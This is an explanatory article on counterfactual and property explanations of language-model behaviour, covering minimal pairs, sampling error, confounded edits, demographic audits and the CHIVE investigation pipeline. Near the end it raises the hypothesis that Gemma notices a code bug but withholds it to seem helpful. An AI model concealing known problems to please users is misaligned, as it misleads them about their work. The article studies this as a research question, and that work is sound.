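# Counterfactual and Property Explanations of Language Model Behaviour

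## Two ways to explain what a model does

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Training on large amounts of text sets the network's billions of numerical weights, and any rules the model follows are spread across those weights rather than written by a person. When a model does something surprising, researchers therefore have to work out why, and their explanations take two forms. In a counterfactual explanation, a researcher compares two nearly identical inputs that produce different behaviour and identifies which difference was responsible. In a property explanation, a researcher describes what many outputs have in common, as when a reviewer calls a model cautious or long-winded.

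One coding mistake can illustrate both kinds of explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the result runs from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers changed only the parameter names, to a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

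The prompt is the text that the model receives, here the script and the user's request. Because the model picks each word partly at random, one prompt can lead to many different answers. Each answer is a sampled output, and Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 of them for each version of the script. A behaviour is something that an output either does or does not do, as defined by a yes/no question. For randomNum, the question was essentially whether the answer puts the top of the range at or near max. A second language model, the judge, answered that question for every output. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The behaviour rate is the share of outputs for which the judge answered yes, and it fell from 87% to 3%.

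The question required the judge to answer no both when an output gave the right range and when it never summarised the range. The drop to 1 in 30 therefore means that the false statement nearly vanished, not that the other 29 outputs were correct. The two rates measure the same thing because the researchers settled on the question before they edited anything and used it unchanged for both versions.

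The counterfactual explanation of the mistake is that Gemma misstates the range because the parameters are named max and min. A property explanation might be "it often misreads small utility functions". This example is invented, and nobody has measured whether it is true. To find out, a researcher would collect many scripts that contain such functions, sample Gemma's answers about each, have a judge mark the misreadings and report how common they are. This procedure does not require matched pairs of scripts. The two explanations are also independent. The renaming result would stand even if Gemma read almost every other small function correctly, and Gemma could also misread half of them for reasons unrelated to names.

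### The definitions and their range

The terms come from *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Developers mostly train a language model by scoring each output on its own, and Pres and colleagues argue that they should also score how outputs to related inputs fit together. Among other things, they are interested in whether a model's descriptions of itself match its conduct, and they sort those descriptions into two types.

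A counterfactual explanation starts from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test, as far as possible. The model behaves differently on the two inputs, and the explanation states either which difference between them caused the change or how the behaviour changed. A property explanation starts from many inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and states what the outputs y₁ to yₙ have in common.

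Pres and colleagues combine each of the two types with four things an explanation can be about. The examples below are theirs, changed from the first person to the third and filled in where they left a gap.

| Subject of the explanation | Counterfactual | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Swapping in numbers from the "Rome" run changes the answer from France to Italy | This feature is active on a certain class of inputs |
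| Behaviours | The model would refuse x₁ but not x₂ | The model is helpful, harmless and honest |
| Uncertainty | The model is more confident on x₁ than on x₂ | The model's accuracy on maths questions is about 70% |
| Weights | Fine-tuning on x₁ rather than x₂ shifts behaviour in a stated way | Training on dataset D makes the model's behaviour formal |

The top row uses the term "activation", which means the set of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position in a text. Pres and colleagues take a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". An experimenter runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", copies an activation from that run into the Paris run, and checks whether the answer becomes "Italy". If it does, the copied numbers carried information about which country the city belongs to. The minimal pair here is two runs of the network, one with the replacement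 and one without. The example in the neighbouring cell describes a component of the network by the inputs that excite it. Its instances therefore share a property of their inputs, but the written definition mentions only shared properties of outputs, so it has to be read a little loosely to cover this example.

The row on behaviours shows a different kind of looseness. Someone who learns that the model would refuse x₁ but not x₂ still does not know which words cause the refusal. That statement counts as a counterfactual explanation only because the last clause of the definition admits a description of the change itself. The randomNum explanation meets a stricter standard because it identifies the difference responsible for the change. The stricter sense is more useful, since a bare report that two inputs have different effects is closer to the observation that needs explaining.

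In the row on uncertainty, the property is a rate, so the 70% accuracy describes a collection of answers rather than any single one. Pres and colleagues also discuss a narrower version, in which a model predicts its chance q of answering one particular question correctly. To check the prediction, an experimenter samples N answers to that question, scores each answer aᵢ as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compares q with the share of right answers, (1/N) Σ aᵢ. Averaging the scores in the same way over a whole class of questions gives the figure in the table.

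In the bottom row, the experimenter varies the training data instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. If an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on x₁ and another on x₂, they can attribute a difference between the copies to the difference between the texts. If they instead observe how a dataset D changes a model's behaviour in general, for instance by making it more formal, they have a property explanation.

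Pres and colleagues wrote the table for models that describe themselves, but both definitions also apply when someone else gives the explanation. "I would refuse this request but not that one", said by Gemma, and "Gemma would refuse this request but not that one" are true under the same conditions, and the same experiment can test both. The explanation of the randomNum mistake came from another model, an automated investigator that ran the edits on Gemma and wrote up the result.

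### The logical form of each claim

A counterfactual explanation has the form "the model does this on x₁ rather than x₂, because of F". It is correct if r(x), the behaviour rate on prompt x, differs markedly between x₁ and x₂, and F is the difference between the prompts that accounts for the gap. For randomNum, r(x₁) is 26/30, r(x₂) is 1/30, and F is the use of max and min as parameter names where the script in x₂ has a and b. Sampling settles whether the rates differ, but F explains the gap only if the prompt edit, the change from x₁ to x₂, altered F and nothing else that matters.

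A property explanation has the form "over distribution D, outputs tend to be P", where D is the reference distribution, the collection of prompts over which the claim is supposed to hold. If r_P(x) is the share of outputs to prompt x that have property P, the claim is that r_P(x) is high on average over prompts drawn from D, and it doesn't involve x₂ or F.

In ordinary speech, people tend to leave out one of the terms. "The model is cautious" omits D, so two people may disagree about the model while agreeing about every output, because one is thinking of medical questions and the other of requests for code. "It got the range wrong because of the parameter names" omits x₂. The experiment compared the names max and min with a and b, and some other pair might have produced the mistake just as often.

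*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes the idea of a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", from the philosopher Peter Lipton. It gives the example of an insect classified as a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings instead of two. The number of wings is a good answer even for someone who knows nothing else about the insect, because the answer only has to distinguish the two possibilities. The corresponding question about Gemma is why it gives the range as 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11. Dozens of lines in the script contribute to the answer in some way, but a minimal pair lets the researcher leave nearly all of them out of the explanation.

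Researchers used the term "counterfactual explanation" for text classifiers, programs that sort documents into categories, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) defines it in terms of the smallest changes to an input's features that change the predicted category, and connects it with the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a close possible world in which the outcome is different. Such a classifier gives each document one category, so an edit either changes the prediction or doesn't. A language model's answer can vary from one sample to the next, so an edit can change how often it gives a particular answer by any amount, and researchers have to decide how large a change counts.

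Two methods for finding causes, described by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill in *A System of Logic*, can help to distinguish the two forms of explanation. In the method of difference, an inquirer compares a case in which an effect occurs with a case in which it does not, where only one other circumstance differs. If circumstances A, B and C lead to results a, b and c, while B and C alone lead to b and c, then A caused a or was an indispensable part of its cause. In the randomNum experiment, A would be the names max and min, B and C the rest of the prompt, and a the misstated range. In the method of agreement, an inquirer collects cases in which the effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share. If A, B and C lead to a, and so do A, D and E, the inquirer suspects that A is the cause.

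Mill trusted the method of difference more, because one kind of effect can have several causes. In the earlier example, C might have produced a in one case and E in the other, with A contributing to neither. Mill observed that two great artists may share only one circumstance of their upbringing, and that circumstance need not have made either of them great. Similarly, a model might misread one function because of a misleading name and another because of an unfamiliar operator. In Mill's account, agreement among cases is stronger evidence when the cases are more numerous and varied, since it is then less plausible that each has its own separate cause. The method of difference does not need many cases. Comparing the two scripts still provides evidence about why Gemma misreads this function, whatever makes it misread others.

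The comparison with Mill is only an aid. Pres and colleagues do not cite him, and it fits property explanations imperfectly. Mill's inquirer looks for a shared circumstance that precedes the effect. Someone who calls a model cautious has noted that its behaviours resemble one another, and may have no view about what precedes them.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Textbooks and surveys on explainable AI commonly divide explanations into local and global. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes local explanations as accounts of individual predictions, and global explanations as accounts of overall behaviour across many inputs. A more formal treatment shows why local and global explanations should not be equated with counterfactual and property explanations, respectively.

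In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), an explanation is a simple model T that approximates a complicated model f with low error over some region of possible inputs. The explanation is global if the region includes all the inputs that matter for the task. It is local if the region is a ball around one chosen input x*, containing every input x whose distance d(x, x*) is at most some radius r. Local and global explanations therefore differ only in scope, and both counterfactual and property explanations can have either scope. For example, a researcher might find that all 30 answers to the original randomNum prompt have a chatty tone, which would be a property of outputs to a single prompt. A researcher might also rename the parameters in a thousand scripts and report the mean change in behaviour rate across all of them, which would be a counterfactual finding with a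 wide scope.

Some local explanations fit neither form. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* gives token-level attribution as its example of a local method. This method scores each word of a prompt by its influence on one output. Some methods compute such scores from a single run of the model, without comparing two inputs or summarising a collection of outputs.

The other distinction is between explanations of behaviour and explanations of what happens inside the network. Explanations of mechanism can be local, although the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) puts "global or mechanistic" explanations of language models into a single class, opposite the local ones. The experiment with Paris and Rome, for example, concerns the inside of the network but covers only one answer to one short prompt. Accuracy on maths questions covers many prompts and contains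 no information about mechanism.

Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test. They exclude the model's internal computation and the training data that gave rise to the behaviour. Their result on randomNum therefore does not show where in the network the names have their effect, or why training led Gemma to rely on them. Researchers investigating where the effect occurs would again have to choose between the two forms of explanation. They could copy activations from the run on the renamed script into the run on the original and see whether the mistake disappears, or they could gather the texts that strongly activate some component of the network and describe what those texts have in common.

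## What counts as a minimal difference between two inputs

Formally, an attribute is a function that assigns each prompt a value, such as its language, its length, the writer's profession or the parameter names in a script. Prompts x₁ and x₂ are a minimal pair for a feature F if F(x₁) ≠ F(x₂) and G(x₁) = G(x₂) for every other attribute G that could affect the behaviour.

Without the final condition, no two texts would qualify. Renaming max and min to a and b also shortens the script and removes a few copies of the letter x. A researcher can ignore such differences if they do not affect the model, but seldom knows beforehand which ones do. Calling two prompts a minimal pair is therefore partly a guess about the model, and further edits can refute it. For instance, the renaming removed names that suggest a range, but it also replaced whole words with single letters. The automated investigator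 that Karvonen and colleagues used therefore tried other names. Upper and lower also triggered the mistake, while multiplier and offset suppressed it, so the loss of whole words does not explain the result.

### Three senses of "minimal"

An edit can be minimal because it changes the fewest words, changes the fewest attributes, or is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it would have the same effect.

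Suppose a user writes "My wife says I drink too much. Should I cut down?" and a researcher changes "wife" to "doctor". Only one word changes, but the edit gives the warning medical authority, implies that the user has seen a doctor, and removes the fact that the user is married. If the model now recommends cutting down more often, any of these changes could be the reason. A better test of medical authority would compare "My wife, who is a doctor, says" with "My wife, who is a lawyer, says", because both versions mention the marriage and the two professions have similar standing. Conversely, translating the whole message into French replaces nearly every word but, ideally, changes only the language.

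*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives formal definitions for classifiers whose inputs have a fixed list of features. An edit gives some of an input's features new values. An edit that changes the predicted class is irreducible if no edit to only some of the same features also changes the class. It is smallest if no edit to fewer features, whichever they are, changes the class. Every smallest edit is irreducible, but an irreducible edit may not be smallest. Suppose that changing feature A alone changes the class, and that changing B and C together does too, but changing only B or only C does not. The edit to B and C is then irreducible, but it is not smallest because the edit to A involves fewer features.

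Many methods instead look for the edited input at the shortest distance from the original. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a classifier chooses an outing for a friend based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity. For a friend who likes climbing, it chooses the beach on a hot day, the mountains on a mild day and the cinema on a freezing day. Changing "hot" to either "mild" or "freezing" alters only one feature, so both edits are irreducible and change the fewest features possible. If the distance measure puts "mild" closer to "hot" than "freezing" is, only the change to "mild" is minimal by distance.

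These definitions apply to whatever units the researcher chooses. Words are easy to count, but a minimal pair is defined by attributes, and nobody has a complete list of those. Testing for irreducibility doesn't solve this. Replacing "wife" with "doctor" is an irreducible change when the units are words, because it has no smaller part, but it still alters several aspects of the meaning.

### Why a single output from each prompt is not enough

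Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, show that sampling complicates the older idea of a counterfactual explanation. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and a classifier scored the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative but some were positive, so getting a positive story after removing "horrible" doesn't show that the removal changed the sentiment. Removing the word did raise the average score from below zero to above it, though many of the stories were still negative.

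A counterfactual explanation of a sampled behaviour therefore has to compare rates or averages, and Goethals and colleagues let the user choose which. A company that wants generally cheerful stories might look at the average, while one that fears toxic replies would set a very low limit on their rate. Each choice can lead to a different explanation of the same prompt, or to none.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one in which the second prompt is very similar to the first but its output is far from the first output. For a model that samples, Beckers asks whether a distant output is sufficiently probable. The definition suits explanation because when a small change to the input has a large effect, there are few candidates for the cause. However, it needs a baseline when outputs vary as much as the dog stories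 do. Two runs of the same prompt can produce very different stories, so a distant output after an edit is evidence of the edit's effect only if such outputs are more common than they would be without the edit.

Beckers also argues that investigators should find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by simply running it on that prompt. Rival methods use information about the first output to generate the second, which biases the second towards the first and requires access to the model's sampling process. This bias is unhelpful for explanations because it hides the distant outputs that an investigator is looking for. The choice of method matters little for behaviour rates, because both approaches give the edited prompt the same rate when averaged over many first outputs.

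### Searching a prompt for the responsible words

Goethals and colleagues turn their definition into a search for an irreducible set of prompt elements whose removal moves the combined score across a threshold.

1. Generate several outputs from the original prompt, have a classifier score each one, and combine the scores into one number, such as the mean or the share of toxic outputs. Continue only if this number exceeds the threshold.
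2. Divide the prompt into elements, such as words or sentences. Replace one element at a time with underscores, generate new outputs and compute the number again.
3. Record every element whose masking alone brings the number below the threshold. Each of these is a complete explanation.
4. Combine the remaining elements into sets and mask each set in turn, starting with the smallest sets and, among those of equal size, with the ones whose members had the lowest scores.
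5. When a set succeeds, record it and discard all larger sets that contain it. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Three case studies used the search on two openly available models, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 billion).

| Behaviour | Element | Outputs per version | Threshold | Mean elements per explanation (LLaMA, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | Word | 10 | 5 in 10 | 1.12, 1.04 |
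| Toxic text | Word | 100 | 5 in 100 | 1.08, 1.15 |
| Negative story | Sentence | 10 | Mean score of 0 | 2.16, 2.22 |

In the political study, the models wrote news stories from headlines and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. The researchers took the words that appeared most often in explanations of right-leaning stories and looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time for 100 headlines rich in those words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, the rate for the word-rich headlines fell to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the wording matters, although a control that replaced other words in the same headlines with synonyms would have made it stronger.

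Toxic outputs were much rarer, at 0.6% for OLMo over the prompts tested, so this study used 100 outputs per version. Rates for the same prompt could differ greatly between models. For example, an unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs of LLaMA and 3 of 100 runs of OLMo. The researchers also had a model write new prompts around five words drawn from the explanations, and these produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the worst original prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind and standard deviations of about 15 percentage points, this difference could easily be due to chance.

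In the study of negative stories, one long prompt about dog ownership gave LLaMA's stories a mean negativity of 0.96. Masking two sentences that each call something immoral brought the score to zero, but masking either one alone was not enough, which makes the pair irreducible. A different pair, which shared one of those sentences, also brought the score down to the threshold. A prompt can thus have several irreducible explanations, with no reason to single out one as the explanation. Paraphrasing the sentences that the search identified reduced OLMo's average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so the search added little here.

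Masking can also damage the text. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", OLMo's stories were right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but masking "to", which has no political meaning, reduced it to 1 of 10. Masking replaces a word with underscores, and a small model may write a different kind of story when its prompt looks broken. OLMo's searches in the political study also returned 4.77 explanations on average, close to the maximum of five, which suggests that masking almost any word may be enough to change the story's leaning.

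Earlier researchers tried to keep edited text fluent. In 2021, Alexis Ross and colleagues introduced MiCE, which trains a language model to fill in masked parts of a text so that a classifier changes its prediction, and searches for the smallest edit that succeeds. Yair Gat and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model to change one named concept in a text while keeping other named concepts the same, which comes closer to the ideal of changing the fewest attributes.

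The search finds nothing when a model shows the behaviour regardless of what the prompt contains. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative because it suggests that the behaviour comes from the model rather than the phrasing of the input.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

A behaviour rate from 30 outputs estimates the rate that endless sampling would give. For two independent samples with observed rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]. In the randomNum comparison, p₁ is 26/30 and p₂ is 1/30, so the difference is 83 percentage points and the standard error is 7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval from 70 to 97 points.

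This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it gives intervals that are too narrow when samples are small. In their simulations of a single rate, even with 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Applied to 1/30 alone, the formula gives an interval from −3% to 10%, which includes impossible negative rates. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. It runs from about 1% to 17% for 1/30 and from 70% to 95% for 26/30. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method gives an interval of 62 to 92 percentage points for the difference. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the effect of the renaming with either method.

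If an edit instead moved the rate from 6/10 to 4/10, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with an approximate interval from −23 to 63. The edit might have lowered the rate a lot, raised it or done nothing. Even without an edit, if the true rate is 50%, the counts in two samples of ten from the same prompt differ by two or more about half the time. With 50 outputs from each version, the interval for a fall from 30 to 20 would only just exclude zero.

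An investigator who tries many edits and reports the best one needs stronger evidence. For Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation data, the investigator ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, and the renaming was the most informative of those it tried on randomNum. Suppose a prompt has a true rate of 50%, its first sample shows exactly 50%, and fifteen edits to it have no effect. The chance that at least one edit appears to move the rate by 30 points or more is 82% with 10 outputs per version and 2% with 30. On average, the highest of the fifteen observed rates would exceed the true rate by about 27 points with 10 outputs and 16 with 30.

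Selecting the edit with the largest measured change also inflates real effects, because sampling error has often made that change look larger than it is. Measuring the selected edit again on a fresh set of outputs removes this bias, since the new errors did not affect the selection. The renaming result holds even without this step, because widening its first interval to allow for fifteen comparisons still leaves a lower limit of about 63 points. The search for responsible words is more vulnerable to selection errors. If a ten-word headline had a true rate of 70% and no word mattered, searches using 10 outputs per version would still produce at least one false single-word explanation about 38% of the time.

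Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found a related error in an early draft of their own work. They had given a model the same profiles under names from six demographic groups and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This gap was about 2.4 times the typical difference between two runs of an identical prompt, and they took it for a substantial disparity. They later proved that the expected gap among k random draws grows with k, even when the groups do not differ. For six draws from a bell curve, it is 2.25 times the expected gap between two. A comparison between six groups therefore needs a baseline that also uses six draws.

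Researchers can also discard unclear results. Karvonen and colleagues investigated only behaviours with an initial rate of at least 30%. In their evaluation, they counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if the change was at most 15. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same procedure to produce training data, with 10 outputs per version. One group of its edits consists of those that changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 10. At a true rate of 50%, an edit with no effect would appear to change the rate by at least 50 points about 4% of the time with 10 outputs from each version, and about once in 7,000 times with 30.

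### Edits that change more than one thing

A confounded edit changes something besides its target, and more sampling does not fix this. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, the investigator sometimes altered several factors at once and sometimes made accidental changes while editing a long conversation. A second model compared the two texts, without knowing the result, and flagged such cases. This removed 139 of 1,433 claims for Gemma. Comparing texts is a reasonable way to find additional edits, but it is less suited to a single edit with several meanings, such as changing "wife" to "doctor".

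One way to look for additional meanings is to ask the model what it perceives. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the researchers altered application materials to suggest an applicant's race and gender, then asked each model to name both. When the models answered, their answers closely matched what the researchers had intended. This confirms that the edit changed F, but not whether it changed any other attribute G. Morla and colleagues also asked about social class, and found that a model's impression of an applicant's class varied with the race the name suggested. They therefore attribute any disparity to everything a name conveys, including how familiar it is.

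Changing a name can also change features of the input that have no social meaning, such as the number of tokens, the fragments into which language models divide text. A common name may be one token, while a rarer name takes several. Among the 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), those that take several tokens are concentrated in the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups. An effect of splitting names into several tokens could therefore be mistaken for an effect of race. Using many names for each group does not solve the problem if the groups still differ in their average number of tokens. The researcher would also have to match names by number of tokens.

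In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different signals of the same demographic group have the same effect. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. The signal was a first name, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, an explicit label or the use of African American Vernacular English. For each signal, they measured how far the answer to each question shifted from the answer to the same question without any signal.

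Two lists of names for the same race shifted the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other signals at only 0.49. For the same kind of signal, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98. Part of that similarity arises because adding any name or any earlier conversation alters the prompt in much the same way for both groups. The conclusions about bias also depended on the signal. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

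### Race and gender as features

The idea of a minimal pair faces a deeper objection when it is applied to social categories. In audit studies, researchers send out applications or requests that differ only in a signal of race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a person would have been treated worse if their race, and only their race, had been different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that this question rests on a mistake about what race is. In her view, a racial category consists partly of the social facts that accompany it, such as where people live and how institutions treat them. An experiment that changes race but holds those facts fixed therefore removes part of what it is meant to study. Other scholars have made the same argument about sex.

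In an example of this difficulty from Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2025), a prosecutor reads two arrest files that differ only in the race of the person arrested. Both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects to see a Black arrestee in such a file, but not a White one. Under the definition of a minimal pair, the typicality of the combination of race and place is another attribute G. Nobody can change the race while keeping both the place and the typicality the same.

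One reply is to limit the claim. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a bundle of sticks and suggest studying the effect of one stick at a time, such as a name or a neighbourhood. *What's in a Name?* (2024) takes this position on language models. It changes names and claims to identify their effect on a model's output, but not the effect of race.

Leavitt (2026, *Which Effect of Race?*) replies that both sides wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Let y(z, v) be a decision-maker's response to a file with racial category z and other attributes v. An effect of race is any difference y(1, v) − y(0, v′). Setting v equal to v′ gives the usual effect with all else equal. Letting v and v′ each follow the pattern typical of their racial group gives what Leavitt calls the within-race effect. Both effects are well defined because a researcher can put any combination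 of race and other attributes into a file.

The choice of definition can change the result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates and found no detectable preference when all else was equal, but a positive one under the within-race definition. The within-race definition still allows an experiment, but the two files are no longer a minimal pair. They differ in many ways, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

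A researcher can run both kinds of experiment on a language model because they control the whole prompt. They can change a name in the prompt and measure the effect on the behaviour rate. Kohler-Hausmann's objection restricts how they may describe the cause of that effect, but does not cast doubt on the measurement. "Because the user's name is Tyrone" can be a sound explanation where "because the user is Black" is not. Tonneau and colleagues found disagreements among signals, which are a practical reason to distinguish the two explanations.

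### Changes that should not matter

Even differences that don't change a prompt's meaning can affect a model's answers. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing only the prompt's format shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on some tasks by up to 76 percentage points. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the formatting choices they varied included separators, capital letters and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the sensitivity persisted in larger models, in prompts with more worked examples, and in models trained to follow instructions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

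Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, question how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected. They conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still calls the sensitivity well documented, but some of its most striking figures come from older models, such as a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Having a judge answer a fixed yes/no question about each output should avoid the worst effects of rigid scoring, as long as the judge recognises the same behaviour in different words.

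How sensitive a model is to wording and format also depends on the behaviour. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which the order of the options, their labels or a paraphrase strongly affected models' answers to survey questions about values and politics. An edit to the content of such a question may also change its format, so counterfactual explanations of these answers need particular care.

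Repeated sampling cannot reveal this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that rerunning a prompt tests whether a result is repeatable, and that testing whether it is robust requires changing the wording. The 2024 hiring audit used four versions of its prompt, made by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back. The measured effects of race and gender varied only modestly across versions, often within the range expected from estimation error.

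Karvonen and colleagues built a similar test into their data. They recorded the intent of each edit, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and had an agent redo the edit from that description. Some behaviours were too unstable to pass. For example, the heroine of one story changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. For Gemma, 1,433 of 1,637 claims passed.

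## What a prompt edit shows about a cause

Renaming randomNum's parameters was one experiment by CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a program Karvonen and colleagues built to find unexpected behaviour in language models and test what causes it. CHIVE has run thousands of such investigations. It records every edit and the resulting behaviour rate, so readers can compare what each experiment measured with what the investigator concluded.

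### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, reads each prompt with its 30 answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour appears in at least 30% of the answers, Opus writes the yes/no question that will define the behaviour.
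3. Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, collects 30 new answers to each edited version and compares the behaviour rates. It tries between 5 and 15 edits, including some meant to refute rival explanations, and then writes a report.
4. Opus reads the experiments again, this time as a reviewer, and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. For evaluation data, the researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that reach 8.

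The reviewer starts afresh, but it is the same model as the investigator, so the two may share blind spots.

An investigation with these settings costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues reduced this to about $0.90 per investigation, or $26,000 for 28,330 investigations, by using 10 answers per version, fewer edits and a single review. Most earlier studies of this kind planted a known hint in the prompt and checked whether it changed the answer. CHIVE looks for causes that nobody planted, and at these prices it can do so for thousands of behaviours.

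The researchers then turn each investigation's experiments into up to two true and two false counterfactual claims. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points in either direction. The researchers label the claims true or false using the 50-point and 15-point thresholds given earlier, which exclude moderate causes as well as unclear results. For example, an edit that eliminates a behaviour with an initial rate of 40% cannot supply a true claim, because it changes the rate by only 40 points.

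The researchers then apply three filters. Two are the tests for reproducibility and confounded edits described earlier. The third, which removes far more claims, uses a language model to score each explanation from 1 to 4 for how concrete its mechanism is. The researchers drop explanations that score below 3, such as the explanation that a story's characters have certain names whenever elements A, B and C are present. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations gave 4,433 claims. The concreteness filter, together with balancing the true and false claims, reduced these to 1,637, and the other two filters left 1,294. The final collection therefore favours behaviours whose cause is easy to put into words. Karvonen and colleagues report that such behaviours were rarer in more capable models, and the largest model they studied, Qwen3.5-397B, had the fewest claims left.

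Two investigations of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, illustrate what CHIVE finds. In one, a user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, after writing in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When Opus moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 answers, which is about the one-in-seven rate expected from choosing two of the 14 shows at random.

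In the other investigation, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers. When Opus replaced his name with a fictional one, a peace-seeking leader appeared in 3 of 30.

### Measured rates and written explanations

Karvonen and colleagues take all their evaluation labels from the measured rates, not the written reports. Anyone can rerun an edit and check the rate. A weaker investigator would test less interesting ideas, but its measurements would be just as valid. The reports depend on the investigator's judgement, and the researchers expect many of them to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. The report on randomNum is a good example because it is mostly sound.

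| Version of the prompt | Answers that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters named upper and lower | 57% |
| Parameters named range and offset | 20% |
| Parameters named a and min | 17% |
| Parameters named multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Parameters named max and offset | 7% |
| Parameters named a and b | 3% |
| Original names, function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
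| Original names, with a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

The rates for different names support the main conclusion that pairs of names suggesting the two ends of a range lead Gemma to misstate the range. The 93% rate for the isolated function also makes it unlikely that the rest of the script is responsible.

The report is less reliable on the effect of asking Gemma to find bugs. Opus tested whether Gemma notices the problem but doesn't mention it, in order to be helpful. It marked this hypothesis as refuted because the error persisted in 43% of answers when the user asked for bugs. However, the request had halved the error rate, a drop of 43 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 22 to 65), so the wording of the request clearly matters. Gemma may have been withholding criticism, or the request may have led it to trace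 the code more carefully, and this edit cannot distinguish the two.

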